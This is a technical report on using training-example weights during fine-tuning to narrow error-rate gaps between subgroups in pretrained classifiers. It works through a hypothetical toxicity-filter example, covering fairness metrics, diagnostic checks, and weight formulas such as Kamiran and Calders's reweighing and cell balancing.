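# Reweighting training data to reduce subgroup disparity in pretrained models

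## Subgroup disparity, data weights and pretrained models

Reweighting is a way of correcting a machine-learning model by changing how much each training example counts. People usually use it when a model makes more errors on one part of its data than on another. For example, a comment filter might wrongly remove more posts about one religion, or a diagnostic model might miss more cases in women. A subgroup is a part of the data that shares some attribute, such as sex, dialect or type of scanner. A disparity, or gap, is the difference between two subgroups in a stated metric on the same test set. If the training data contain few examples from a subgroup, reweighting makes each of them count for more.

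These gaps can be large even in models whose average accuracy looks good. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public set of reader comments rated for toxicity by people. The classifier misclassified 5.35% of test comments, but its error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no identity. The gap was 16.7 points for comments mentioning Black people and only 3.8 points for those mentioning Christians. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar data, a similar classifier reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on its worst combination of identity and label.

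Part of a gap can come from the test comments rather than the model. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), GLM, a large language model, flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people as hateful, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When the comparison kept the wording fixed and changed only the identity, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with an uncertainty interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

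### From a pretrained model to a decision

Developers rarely train a classifier from scratch. They first pretrain a neural network on a huge general collection of text or images, with no particular task in mind. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training from the pretrained parameters on a much smaller set of examples labeled for one task. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard workflow of modern machine learning. Its classifier for comments starts from BERT, a language model pretrained on books and English Wikipedia.

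The weights discussed here are applied during fine-tuning, so they don't correct imbalances in the pretraining data. Wu (2026) points out in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* that web-scale collections contain very little technical writing and very little text in some languages. A model can therefore be worse at processing one subgroup's language even before fine-tuning begins.

In a network fine-tuned for a yes-or-no task, such as detecting toxic comments, disease or fraud, most layers turn the input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer combines the features linearly, and a standard formula converts the result into a score R between 0 and 1. A higher score means that "yes" is more likely. A toxicity classifier flags a comment if R is above a chosen threshold t, usually 0.5, and lets it through otherwise. Raising t produces fewer false alarms but more misses. *Equality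 of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes this as a tradeoff between sensitivity and specificity.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is exactly t. Training with weights moves this boundary by changing the model that produces the scores. Changing t also moves it, without retraining, so an improvement credited to weights might be achievable by changing t alone.

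### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on 10,000 labelled comments to detect toxic ones. Subgroup A might be comments that mention a religion, and subgroup B all the others. The test set has 2,000 comments, with the subgroups in the same proportions as the training set.

| Cell | Training comments | Test comments |
|---|---|---|
| A, toxic | 300 | 60 |
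| A, not toxic | 700 | 140 |
| B, toxic | 900 | 180 |
| B, not toxic | 8,100 | 1,620 |

Each row is a cell, which is one subgroup combined with one label. Many papers call this a "group", which is confusing because other papers use the same word for a subgroup. The base rate, the share of a subgroup whose true label is positive, is 30% in A and 10% in B. Base rates differ in real data as well. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that 7.99% of all comments in Civil Comments are toxic, compared with 15.05% of those that mention men.

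Suppose the developer starts with unweighted training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss with every example counted once. On the test set, the model finds 42 of the 60 toxic comments in A (70%) and 144 of the 180 in B (80%). The detection rate is lower in A, even though the model misses more comments in B (36, compared with 18 in A). Finding six more toxic comments in A would close the gap.

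### Measuring the gap

Y is the true label (1 for toxic), Ŷ is the classifier's decision and G is the subgroup. Every metric below except the last is a probability in subgroup A minus the same probability in subgroup B.

**Positive-prediction rate.** The demographic parity gap compares how often the classifier flags anything, rightly or wrongly:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

A demographic parity gap of zero means that both subgroups are flagged equally often. In the running example, a perfect classifier would flag 30% of A and 10% of B, a gap of 20 points. Hardt and colleagues make the general objection that when the label correlates with the subgroup, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity. They add that a classifier can satisfy it while selecting accurately in one subgroup and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. The metric makes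 more sense when the labels themselves are suspect, for example when past hiring decisions favoured men and a model trained on them would do the same.

**True positive rate and false negative rate.** The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, and its gap is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

which comes to 70% − 80% = −10 points here. The false negative rate is the share it misses, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G). Since the two rates add up to one, the false negative gap is the same number with its sign flipped: 30% − 20% = +10 points. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, prefer the second form because their concern is medicine, where a miss may cost a life.

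Hardt and colleagues called a true positive gap of zero "equal opportunity". They had in mind positive outcomes that people want, such as a loan, where equal true positive rates mean equal chances for those who would repay. For a toxicity filter, the positive outcome is having a comment removed. Equal true positive rates protect the people whom toxic comments target, but do nothing for people whose harmless comments the filter removes.

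**Average odds.** For that author the false positive rate matters: the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G). When both the true positive and the false positive rates match across subgroups, the classifier satisfies what Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds. Average odds squeezes the two gaps into one number, and AIF360, an open-source library of fairness metrics, contains two versions of it. Writing TPR and FPR for the two rates:

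signed: [(FPR in A − FPR in B) + (TPR in A − TPR in B)] / 2

absolute: [|FPR in A − FPR in B| + |TPR in A − TPR in B|] / 2

The signed and absolute versions can disagree badly. In the running example, the true positive gap is −10 points. Suppose the model also flagged harmless comments 10 points more often in A than in B, making it worse for A in both respects. The signed version would be zero, which looks like perfect fairness, while the absolute version would be 10 points. An "average odds" figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it reports.

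**Worst-group accuracy.** This is the lowest accuracy over all cells:

min over cells (g, y) of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, G = g)

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that worst-group accuracy indicates how a model would do if the test data were weighted heavily towards the hardest cell. Every comment in a cell has the same label, so accuracy in a toxic cell is the true positive rate, and accuracy in a harmless cell is one minus the false positive rate. Worst-group accuracy in the running example is therefore 70%, unless the model wrongly flags more than 30% of the harmless comments in any subgroup.

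Some papers instead take the minimum over whole subgroups, which changes the score a lot. If the model never flagged a harmless comment, its accuracy would be (42 + 140) / 200 = 91% in A, 98% in B and 97.3% overall. The same model would then score 70%, 91% or 97.3%, depending on how accuracy is averaged.

The choice of cells matters just as much. For Civil Comments, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses 16 overlapping cells, from eight identities and two labels. LaBonte and colleagues merge the identities into a single attribute, whether a comment mentions any of them, and get four cells, so worst-group accuracies from the two set-ups are not comparable.

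### The weighted loss

Training works by making a loss small. For a classifier the loss on example i, written ℓᵢ, is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is near zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. Unweighted training minimises the plain average of these losses. Weighted training minimises

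L = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

where n is the number of training examples and wᵢ is the weight of example i. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, write the objective in this form, with a weight of 1 for every example of the common class and a larger weight ρ for the rare one. Setting every wᵢ to 1 gives back unweighted training. Only the relative sizes matter for where the minimum lies, since doubling every weight doubles L everywhere.

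In the running example, the toxic comments of subgroup A make up 3% of the average, and the harmless comments of subgroup B make up 81%. A model that has to compromise will mostly favour the 81%. Suppose the developer wants all four cells to count equally, which is one target among several and not always a good one. There are three ways to do this.

*Upweighting* multiplies each example's loss by n / (4 × size of its cell), so a toxic comment in A gets a weight of 10,000 / 1,200 = 8.33 and a harmless comment in B gets about 0.31. Every cell then has a total weight of 2,500.

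*Upsampling* keeps the loss the same but changes how often the training algorithm draws each example. For each place in a batch, the algorithm picks one of the four cells at random and then a random comment from that cell. Each toxic comment in A has probability 1/4 × 1/300 = 1/1,200 per draw, compared with 1/10,000 under uniform drawing, so the ratio is again 8.33.

*Subsetting* throws data away. The smallest cell has 300 comments, so the developer keeps a random 300 from each cell and trains on 1,200 comments with a weight of 1 each.

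Upweighting, subsetting and upsampling all have the same objective in expectation. The expected unweighted loss is a sum over cells of each cell's share of the data, π, times its average loss. Upweighting multiplies each term by 1/(4π), which cancels the π and leaves a quarter of each cell's average loss. The sum is then the expected loss on a dataset with equal cells. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) proved this for upweighting and subsetting, with any loss function and any number of cells, in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*. LaBonte and colleagues note the same equivalence between upweighting and upsampling.

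The three are equivalent in expectation, meaning with unlimited data, but they can behave quite differently in an actual fine-tuning run because subsetting discards 8,800 of the developer's 10,000 comments.

Terminology is also inconsistent. LaBonte and colleagues note that other papers call subsetting "subsampling" or "downsampling", and that one well-known paper calls upsampling "reweighting". This report uses "reweighting" for all three methods.

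### Where fairness weights come from

The use of weights against discrimination goes back to *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). Kamiran and Calders (2011) set out the method in full, under the name "reweighing", in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They wanted a classifier trained on biased records, such as an employment bureau's hiring history, to give both subgroups positive predictions at the same rate. This goal is demographic parity, not equal error rates. They left the labels unchanged and weighted each record by the expected frequency of its combination of subgroup and label, if the two were independent, divided by the observed frequency.

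People now use the method for both. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applies the same weights in the loss function of models that predict which patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction, to even out performance across subgroups. Ionescu and colleagues found that a method built for one kind of equality can produce the other partly by making the better-served subgroup worse off.

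### The order of the work

A developer who wants to shrink a gap with weights should first diagnose its cause, because a model can miss more toxic comments in A for reasons that weights cannot fix, such as inconsistent labels. If weights could plausibly help, the developer computes them, trains with them, and checks whether any subgroup got worse. For example, if the true positive rates in A and B meet at 75%, the gap is gone but B's rate has fallen by 5 points. The developer also has to estimate the remaining gap and its uncertainty, which is hard with 60 toxic test comments in A. The weighted and unweighted models should be compared over several training runs, since two runs that differ only in their random seed will not give identical results. Finally, the developer should report the metric, the cells, the threshold and the results for each subgroup.

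## Deciding whether weights can reduce the disparity

Whether weights can close a gap between subgroups depends on its cause, because weights don't add examples, correct labels or supply information that the inputs lack.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a subgroup's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that the best possible classifier would make from the given inputs. The other two terms are defined using the majority vote, for each input, of copies of the same model trained on many random samples of data. Bias is the error of that vote compared with the best classifier, and variance comes from individual models departing from the vote. The error gap between two subgroups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. More examples can shrink a difference in variance and a more flexible model can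 shrink a difference in bias, but a difference in noise calls for new input variables.

If a model can't fit both subgroups at once, upweighting one mostly moves error onto the other, which may or may not be worthwhile.

### Too few examples

Subgroup A in the running example has 1,000 training comments and subgroup B has 9,000, so it is natural to blame scarcity. In *Representation Matters* (2021), the loss of a subgroup with n_g examples, in a training set of n, follows a power law:

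ℓ_g = σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The σ term shrinks as the subgroup gets more examples, and the τ term shrinks as the whole training set grows. The last term, δ_g, does not shrink with more data. These constants can differ between subgroups, so the best mixture of training data need not be balanced.

Weights don't change n_g. A developer who multiplies the loss of the 300 toxic comments in A by 8.33 still has only 300 of them. The weights help if the model was fitting the other 9,700 comments at their expense, but they can't add insults that are missing from the 300. Chen and colleagues suggest training on growing random subsets of the data and plotting each subgroup's error. If the error in A is still falling steeply at full size, more comments from A would probably help more than weights.

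Even adding real examples doesn't always help. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a case study on intensive-care data, found no subgroup whose share of the training data had a statistically significant relationship with the model's performance on that subgroup. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 343 mixtures of four cells on each of four datasets, one of them drawn from Civil Comments. Many unbalanced mixtures scored about as well as the balanced one.

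Pan and colleagues also used a simplified mathematical model to choose better targets than balance. On synthetic pictures of birds against land or water, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% with the original data, 36.6% after upsampling to balance, 54.1% after upsampling to their own target, and 83.7% after subsetting to balance. They picked this starting mixture because the theory predicted a large advantage for their target, so the advantage is probably smaller elsewhere.

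### A label that correlates with the attribute

A model can also use the attribute itself as evidence for the label. If 30% of comments that mention a religion are toxic, compared with 10% of the others, the mere mention of a religion may push a comment's score up. The usual remedy is joint balancing, which uses Kamiran and Calders's weights to make label and subgroup independent:

w(y, g) = P(y) P(g) / P(y, g)

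In the running example, a toxic comment in A gets a weight of 0.12 × 0.10 / 0.03 = 0.4, and a harmless one gets 1.26. The model already misses too many toxic comments in A, and a weight of 0.4 would probably make it miss more. These weights would make sense if the model were instead flagging too many harmless comments in A.

Joint balancing can fail even when the gap is in the right direction. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) added artificial correlations to four tasks, balanced the training data, and tested on data without the correlations.

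| Task | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits; noise colour correlates with the label | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Review ratings; altered words correlate with the rating | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits; a further marker also correlates with the label | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits; noise colour depends on both label and attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked very well in the plain digits task, where worst-group accuracy was 38.0% without it. It failed in the task with an additional marker because the weights accounted only for the noise colour, so the model could still rely on the marker. It failed in the last task because the colour combined the label and the attribute, leaving no separate attribute signal for the model to ignore.

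The review task is the closest to comment moderation. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy above the 9.2% of a model trained with only the two labels balanced, but it lowered accuracy on the training distribution from 65.8% to 57.4%. Schrouff and colleagues explain the drop by the direction of cause and effect. A digit determines what its image looks like, whereas the text of a review determines its rating. Balancing on the rating therefore selects on an effect of the text, which creates a new association between the useful parts of the text and the attribute. Readers assign toxicity labels after reading the comment, so a developer who balances toxicity data should probably expect some loss of accuracy of this kind.

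Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing succeeds if two conditions hold in the original data. Within each subgroup, the irrelevant features must carry no information about the label or the relevant features. Among examples with the same label, the relevant features must have the same distribution in every subgroup. In the running example, the second condition would require toxic comments about religion to look like other toxic comments apart from the mention of religion. This is doubtful, since insults against believers have their own vocabulary.

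The same researchers show how to distinguish kinds of failure without knowing the full causal structure. Their example is detecting blond hair in celebrity photos, where half of the people not labelled male are blond but only about 7% of the men are. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a pretrained network raised it to 72.6% but hardly changed the gap in error rates, so poor features were probably not the main problem. They then trained on the unbalanced data with a penalty on any dependence of the predictions on gender given the label. Worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%, which suggests that some other attribute also correlates with hair colour.

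### Different base rates and missing labels

Whether a difference in base rates is a problem depends on where the model will be used. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that nobody can settle this from the training data alone, because opposite causal stories can fit the same data. Someone who knows the domain has to decide which links between subgroup and label the model should keep. If 30% of A's comments and 10% of B's will still be toxic when the filter is in use, the difference helps prediction, and weights that erase it distort the scores. If A's training comments came from an unusually hostile forum, weights can restore the base rate expected in use. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, removing a real difference caused extra misses in the subgroup with the higher base rate.

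A recorded base rate can also be wrong. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, model a training set that is missing some of one subgroup's positives. Suppose two-thirds of this subgroup's comments in some region of the input space are toxic, so the best classifier flags all of them. If only a third of the subgroup's toxic comments reach the training set, the region has two toxic comments for every three harmless ones, and a classifier trained without weights learns to flag nothing there. Giving the remaining toxic comments a weight of 3 restores the original ratio. Blum and Stangl choose the weight that makes the subgroup's share of positives match the other subgroup's, which is correct only if the true base rates are equal. Their results also assume unlimited data.

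Mislabelling is harder to undo, because the toxic comments stay in the data under the wrong label. Suppose raters miss each toxic comment in A with the same probability ν. A borderline comment, with a 50% chance of being toxic, then has only a (1 − ν)/2 chance of being labelled toxic. To move the boundary back, comments labelled toxic need (1 + ν)/(1 − ν) times the weight of those labelled harmless, or 1.67 times if raters miss a quarter of toxic comments. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) argues more generally that suitable weights can make training on biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones, under an assumed model of how the bias arose.

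Whether reweighting helps depends mostly on that assumption. ν can't be determined from the training data, and raters rarely miss comments at random. If they never recognise a certain coded insult, the data contain no correctly labelled example of it to upweight. The developer has to get a sample relabelled.

Missing labels do not always create a gap, though. Jones and Glocker marked 25% of the positive patients in one subgroup as negative, in 11 pairings of a medical image dataset with an attribute such as sex or age. For each pairing, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the clean ones. Accuracy fell significantly only where a classifier could easily recognise the subgroup from the image. In chest X-rays, where sex is almost perfectly recognisable, a model can learn separate rules for men and women, and the bad labels distort one of them. Where the subgroups look alike,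 the model has to use one rule for both, and the other subgroup's correct labels mostly offset the bad ones.

### A harder task

Sometimes a subgroup is harder to classify. For example, the correct label for a comment that mentions a religion might more often depend on the post it replies to, which the classifier never sees. Chen and colleagues prove that when subgroups differ in noise in this way, no model can have a zero gap on average without extra information or added bias or variance. Since the best classifier has neither bias nor variance, equality without new information means making the better-served subgroup worse off. Weights can do that, but a developer should know that this is how they would close the gap.

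Chen and colleagues recommend measuring more variables, and choosing them by looking for clusters of examples where the gap is largest. For comments, adding the parent post to the input might reduce the gap more than any set of weights.

### What the pretrained model brings

Fine-tuning starts from features learned from someone else's data. Schrouff and colleagues point out that balancing can't by itself separate the relevant features from the attribute. If the last layer is linear, the features must already separate the two. Otherwise, a model trained on balanced data may still be biased.

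Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested how much bias from pretraining survives when all layers of an image model are fine-tuned. They pretrained one network to recognise gender and three control networks to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 celebrity photos for 11 other attributes. The gender network was more biased than the controls for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags, but no more biased for the other seven attributes.

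Bias persisted more when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning images. The gender network and the control converged after about 512 images for earrings but only after about 4,096 for eyebags.

The eyebags experiment is especially useful because it compares using new data with using weights. Women made up 20% of the people with eyebags in both the fine-tuning and test data, and the false positive rates for women and men differed by about 46 percentage points. AUC below measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives, where 1 is perfect.

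| Women's share of eyebag images | Gap with new images | AUC | Gap with weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (unchanged) | 46 points | 0.88 | 45 points | 0.89 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 | 34 points | 0.89 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 | 17 points | 0.86 |

Reweighting achieved more than half of the reduction that new images did, and it required no new photos. This is encouraging, but the experiments used one older architecture, ResNet50, and fine-tuned every layer. An earlier study by Salman and colleagues found that pretrained bias persisted even when the fine-tuning data were free of it. Wang and Russakovsky think this is probably because Salman's team froze some layers.

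Pretrained models can also lack features for a subgroup. Wang and Russakovsky simulated this with pairs of attributes, such as blond and brown hair, treated as two appearances of one class ("light hair"). After fine-tuning on 128 images, a network pretrained on only one appearance had an AUC 0.124 lower on the other. Raising the neglected appearance from 10% to 30% of the positive examples closed the gap in six of 12 pairs with 128 images and in eight with 1,024.

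### When a subgroup's share matters

In the evidence so far, changing a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data sometimes helps a lot and sometimes does nothing. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that a developer can check before fine-tuning. According to its latent separation hypothesis, a subgroup's share matters when examples with the same label but from different subgroups lie far apart in the pretrained model's features. If toxic comments in A and B have nearly the same features, a toxic comment from B is almost as informative about A as one from A.

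They measure the distance with total variation. For two distributions P and Q over feature values,

TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

where S is any set of feature values. If some region of the feature space contains 40% of the toxic comments in A and 25% of those in B, the distance is at least 0.15. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Now freeze the features and train the last layer twice, on two datasets that differ only in subgroup shares. Let ε be an upper limit on the distance between the subgroups' features, among positives and also among negatives. Alloula and colleagues prove that for each subgroup g

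|Acc₁(g) − Acc₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

where Acc₁ and Acc₂ are the two models' accuracies on the same test distribution, averaged equally over positives and negatives (balanced accuracy). The proof is short. A last layer flags every comment whose features fall in a certain region. A subgroup's chance of falling in that region is within ε of the chance for everyone with the same label, so each model's accuracy on the subgroup is within ε of its overall accuracy. Comparing two models doubles the ε and adds the difference between their overall accuracies.

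The guarantee is loose. With ε = 0.05 and overall accuracies half a point apart, a subgroup's accuracy could still move by 10.5 points, which is as large as the gap in the running example. So the practical support for the hypothesis comes from the experiments.

Alloula and colleagues used coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and Civil Comments. For each attribute they built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Each set went through nine runs, from three base models and three random data splits. The base models had already trained on a random part of the same dataset. The results for comments, in points of balanced accuracy gained by a subgroup as its share goes from 0% to 100%, were:

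| Comments split by | All layers fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Mention of race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Mention of religion | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mention of gender | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Year of comment | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Random split | 0.8 | −0.1 |

If the trend for religion carried over to the running example, raising A's share of the data from 10% to 50% would gain it about 1.2 points, a small part of the 10-point gap.

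Across the datasets, subgroups with a larger distance were more sensitive to their share, and the pattern held for last-layer training, full fine-tuning and training from scratch. Sensitivity did not correlate consistently with a subgroup's rarity in the base model's training data, the base model's performance on it, or its label imbalance, which are more familiar explanations. Within Civil Comments, however, sensitivity correlated strongly with the base model's accuracy (0.93) and with label imbalance (−0.95) across 12 subgroups, so I would not discard either explanation for toxicity data.

 

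The hypothesis also held when Alloula and colleagues used chest X-rays to fine-tune CheXagent and RAD-DINO, two large models each pretrained on more than a million images. Both models' features separated X-rays more by imaging view and procedure than by patients' gender or race. Balancing the data by view or procedure raised subgroup accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. In at least one of these tests, the baseline training set contained none of the subgroup, and few real datasets lack a subgroup entirely.

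To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, the researchers added a penalty during pretraining that pulled the X-ray subgroups' features together. Each subgroup's accuracy then stopped depending on its share of the data, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. This supports a causal link, but it doesn't show how to build a better model.

The study varied shares of real data at a fixed total size and never weighted the loss. Replacing a comment from B with one from A adds new text, but doubling the weight of an existing comment does not. A small distance is therefore a fairly good reason to expect little from weighting by subgroup, but a large distance doesn't show that weights will work as well as new data.

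The distance is also hard to estimate. With few examples, random fluctuations inflate the estimate. In the skin dataset, with 1,000 test images, even random splits came out more than 0.25 apart. Alloula and colleagues also compute the distance for each feature separately and average the results, which can underestimate the distance between the full feature vectors that the guarantee requires. The estimates are better for ranking attributes than for using in the formula.

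### Which subgroups to weight

The subgroup that shows the gap may be the wrong one to weight. One chest X-ray model performed better on one sex, and resampling by sex didn't fix it. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the model was using them as signs of disease. Once the test data were balanced for these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

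*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recreates this situation in four image and text datasets. In the X-ray version, the label was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was a pacemaker. Pacemaker and label agreed in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other, but were uncorrelated in the test data. The researchers trained 306 models with four mitigation methods and many different groupings. Two of the methods, resampling and group distributionally robust optimisation, use reweighting. The second gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss.

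Averaged over the datasets and the two reweighting methods, the results for the attribute that showed the gap (sex, in the X-rays) were:

| Cells used for weighting | Worst subgroup accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex × label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut × label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex × shortcut × label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
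| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Weighting by the shortcut and the label reduced the disparity between the sexes more than weighting by sex did. Across all four methods, using the sex-like attribute alone gave worse overall test performance than no mitigation in 10 of 16 experiments.

The harm from weighting by sex is small in this table, well within the variation between runs. The training data already had equal numbers of each sex and of each label within each sex, so resampling by sex didn't change the mixture and had no benefit. It might have had an effect if one sex had also been scarce. The study covers only gaps that come from a shortcut, so it doesn't show that sex is the wrong choice when the gap has a different cause.

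The cell annotations don't need to be perfect. Results got worse once more than 10% of the shortcut cells were mislabelled, but they were still better than with unweighted training. Splitting cells more finely made no significant difference, so a developer who is unsure which attribute matters can include a plausible extra one with little loss.

### A diagnostic procedure

A developer can work through these checks before training a full weighted model:

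1. Have new raters relabel a random sample from each subgroup without seeing the old labels. If the old labels miss more positives in A, correct them, or estimate the miss rate and use it in the weights.
2. Ask whether the base rates in the training data match those the model will meet. If they do, don't choose weights whose purpose is to erase the difference.
3. Read the errors in the worst cell, and tabulate the label against every other recorded attribute within each subgroup. Any attribute that predicts the label for no good reason is a candidate for the cells.
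4. Plot each subgroup's error against the amount of training data. A curve that is still falling is an argument for collecting more, and a flat, high one suggests noise or missing features.
5. Estimate the distance between the subgroups' pretrained features, separately for each label, and compare it with random splits of the same sizes. If the two are similar, changing the subgroup's share will probably do little.
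6. Freeze the features and fit the last layer with and without weights on the candidate cells. This takes minutes. If the gap doesn't move, fit a last layer on A alone. If even that does badly on A, the frozen features are a likely culprit, and the developer should try fine-tuning all layers or starting from another pretrained model.

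## Computing the weights and the noise they add

A developer whose checks suggest that weights might help can choose from several formulas, which give very different weights. In the running example, Kamiran and Calders's formula gives each toxic comment in subgroup A a weight of 0.40, while balancing the four cells gives the same comment a weight of 8.33. Both methods are called "reweighting", so if a paper gives only that name, readers can't tell whether these comments counted for more or for less.

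Unequal weights add noise whichever formula the developer picks, because the model depends heavily on a few examples and a different sample of those examples would have produced a different model.

### Weights from counts

Let n be the number of training examples, n_g the number in subgroup g, n_y the number with label y, and n_gy the number in the cell that combines them. In these counts, the formula of Kamiran and Calders is

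w(g, y) = (n_g × n_y / n) / n_gy

They illustrate the formula with ten job applicants. Four of the five men were hired, and two of the five women were. If sex and hiring were independent, three men and three women would have been hired. Each hired woman therefore has a weight of 3/2 = 1.5, and each hired man 3/4 = 0.75. The one rejected man has a weight of 2 because independence would mean two rejected men. The weighted hiring rate is then 60% for both sexes.

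In this example, the women have fewer positive labels, and a positive label is something they want. Subgroup A instead has the higher base rate, and a positive label there means that a comment is toxic. The formula lowers the weight of A's toxic comments so that the weighted base rate is 12% in both subgroups.

The formula moves weight between labels within a subgroup, so each subgroup's total weight stays the same. For example, the 1,000 comments in A have a total weight of 300 × 0.40 + 700 × 1.257 ≈ 1,000, the same as before. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes the formula as increasing the weight of subgroups with limited data, but it doesn't move weight from one subgroup to another.

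Inverse-frequency weights do favour the small parts of the data. The developer divides n by the number of parts times the size of the part:

- by class: n / (2 n_y)
- by subgroup: n / (2 n_g)
- by cell: n / (4 n_gy)

Class balancing is meant for a model that predicts the rare label too seldom. Subgroup balancing gives subgroups A and B equal total weight without changing the base rate in either. Cell balancing equalises the weight of the labels and of the subgroups, and also removes the correlation between label and subgroup.

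| | Kamiran and Calders | Class | Subgroup | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight: A, toxic | 0.40 | 4.17 | 5.00 | 8.33 |
| Weight: A, not toxic | 1.26 | 0.57 | 5.00 | 3.57 |
| Weight: B, toxic | 1.20 | 4.17 | 0.56 | 2.78 |
| Weight: B, not toxic | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Share of total weight in A | 10% | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted base rate in A | 12% | 76% | 30% | 50% |
| Weighted base rate in B | 12% | 45% | 10% | 50% |

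The developer wants to catch more toxic comments in A, which rules out Kamiran and Calders's weights. Class balancing multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by 7.33 in both subgroups, so the model should catch more toxic comments and raise more false alarms in both, with no particular effect on the gap. Subgroup balancing helps if the model is fitting B at A's expense. Cell balancing raises the weighted base rate by more in B (from 10% to 50%) than in A (from 30% to 50%), so part of its effect could be to widen the gap, even though it gives toxic comments in A the largest weight.

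The overall scale of the weights doesn't move the minimum of the loss, but quadrupling every weight makes each step of plain gradient descent four times as long. The formulas above avoid this because their weights sum to n. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, impose the same condition. They look for a less biased part of an already trained network by switching off some of its neurons, and they use cell-balancing weights to decide which. Their setting has C labels and C values of the attribute, with each label usually appearing together with "its" value. If a fraction ρ of the examples follow this pattern, the weights are

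1 / (Cρ) for examples that follow it, and (C − 1) / (C(1 − ρ)) for the exceptions.

With two labels and ρ = 0.95, each exception has a weight of 10 and every other example has a weight of 0.53. If there is no correlation, ρ is 1/C and both formulas give 1.

Some training methods can't use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders resample each cell to its expected size. In the running example, this means drawing 120 toxic comments from A instead of 300, and 880 harmless ones instead of 700. They also propose preferential sampling, which ranks the examples with a preliminary model and then removes or duplicates the ones closest to the decision boundary. This would be a bad idea here because the 180 toxic comments it removes from A would be those with the lowest toxicity scores, the kind the filter already misses.

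### Effective sample size

Suppose that each example's contribution to an average has the same variance σ². An unweighted average of n examples then has a variance of σ²/n, and a weighted average has a variance of σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². The weighted average is therefore as precise as an unweighted average of

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

examples. This is the effective sample size. It equals n when all the weights are equal and falls as they spread out.

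For the 10,000 comments in the running example, the effective sample size is about 9,810 with Kamiran and Calders's weights, 4,220 with class balancing, 3,600 with subgroup balancing and 2,670 with cell balancing. In cell balancing, the 300 toxic comments in A contribute 20,833 of the 37,478 in the sum of squared weights, so 3% of the data produces more than half of the variance. Subsetting to 1,200 comments would leave less than half of cell balancing's effective sample size.

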